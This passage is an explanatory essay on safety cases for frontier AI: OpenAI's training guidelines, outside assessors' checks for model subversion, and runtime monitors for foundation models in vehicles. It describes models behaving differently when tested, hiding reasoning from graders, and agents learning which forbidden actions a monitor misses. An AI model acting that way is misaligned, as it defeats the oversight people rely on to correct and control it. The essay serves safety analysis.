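*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

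The documentation should cover alignment training (which teaches a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude deployment. Some of them address problems that do not arise with brakes. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so developers should track how often this happens and set limits that block further progress when exceeded. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model trained to score well may leave out information needed for monitoring.

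The guidelines also let each senior reviewer veto a training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial press. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the team must respond. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and developers need a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into another model's training data, so that they can remove its effects. These guidelines are more demanding about deadlines than the six vehicle standards, but OpenAI wrote them for itself and can change them.

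OpenAI has since extended the approach. By November, every research job that ran an agent needed a link to an approved safety case, and a model needed a safety review before each move, first from research to internal use and then to outside users. Internal use matters because the failures that led to the pause occurred there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses definitions from the EU AI Act and a Californian law, covers internal models only where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight.

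Outside assessments are still few. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the September guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about the habit of listing risks. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard prevented it, which is consistent with the established practice of tracking successful interventions as well as failures.

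On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they give the assessors less than the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts proves little if the monitors could not have detected one. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information but cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

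### Foundation models inside physical machines

Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that contain foundation models. They mainly propose keeping the model out of direct control. On the shuttle, the model could describe a scene in a fixed format that gives an object's type, position and uncertainty, and conventional software would check the description and reason from it. A Simplex monitor and a verified backup would protect the whole system. If a new model met the same contracts as the old one, engineers might not have to verify the entire shuttle again.

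Researchers have demonstrated several pieces of this design separately:

| Work | What it demonstrated | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking case study | Verification of a learned controller combined with a model of the vehicle | Whether the real vehicle matches the model |
| TARGET | A foundation model turns traffic rules into structured descriptions, from which other software builds driving tests | Failures that the written rules do not cover |
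| SAFE | A foundation model turns accident reports into simulated crashes | Accidents unlike those in the reports |
| NeuroSymLand | Software reasons about safe drone landings from explicit statements, with probabilities, about what the camera shows | Errors in translating images into statements |
| RusTReach | Real-time prediction of reachable states guards a learned navigation system | Hazards missing from the prediction model |

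The complete design remains a proposal. In the two examples that use a foundation model, the model helps write tests, and other software can check its output before anyone relies on it. The examples that operate during a flight or journey guard learned perception or navigation. According to Zheng and colleagues, building verified planners that use foundation models is an open research problem.

The booking agent could use the same division of labour. It would propose changes in a fixed format, and a small program would reject any schedule that left a shuttle without an inspection for more than 30 days. This check would not depend on why the agent proposed the change. If the operator also asked the agent to answer passengers' complaints, the program could not check whether the replies were fair, because nobody can write a comparable rule for fairness.

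### Unknown hazards and evasion

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) approaches the safety of frontier AI using established practice from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's experience gives some support to the view that this practice transfers with adaptation. The company paused a deployment, turned failures into tests and restored access in stages. These ordinary safety engineering measures revealed and corrected faults that earlier evaluations had missed.

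Sceptics can reply that the practice depends on analysts being able to list the hazards and on the system not trying to evade its monitor. Listing the hazards was already difficult for the shuttle, whose engineers overlooked a hill, and it is much harder for an agent whose next task nobody has chosen yet.

Evasion differs from hazards such as rain on a camera because an agent may learn where its monitor is weak. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of forbidden actions in a test. If an agent can work out which 1% and takes only those, the monitor will miss every one, so the measured rate doesn't indicate the danger. OpenAI recognises the problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability grows, and it proposes that the industry's first shared capability limit should depend on how well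 developers can monitor their models.

Runtime assurance is less vulnerable to evasion than this suggests. The proof behind a Simplex monitor holds whatever the main controller commands, so it would hold even for a malicious controller, provided it could not alter the monitor, its sensors or the backup. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on what the agent writes, whereas the 30-day rule depends only on the schedule and on honest inspection records. The operator can protect that rule by keeping it and the workshop's own signed records in an account that the agent cannot change. This is much harder if the agent's job is to administer the operator's accounts.
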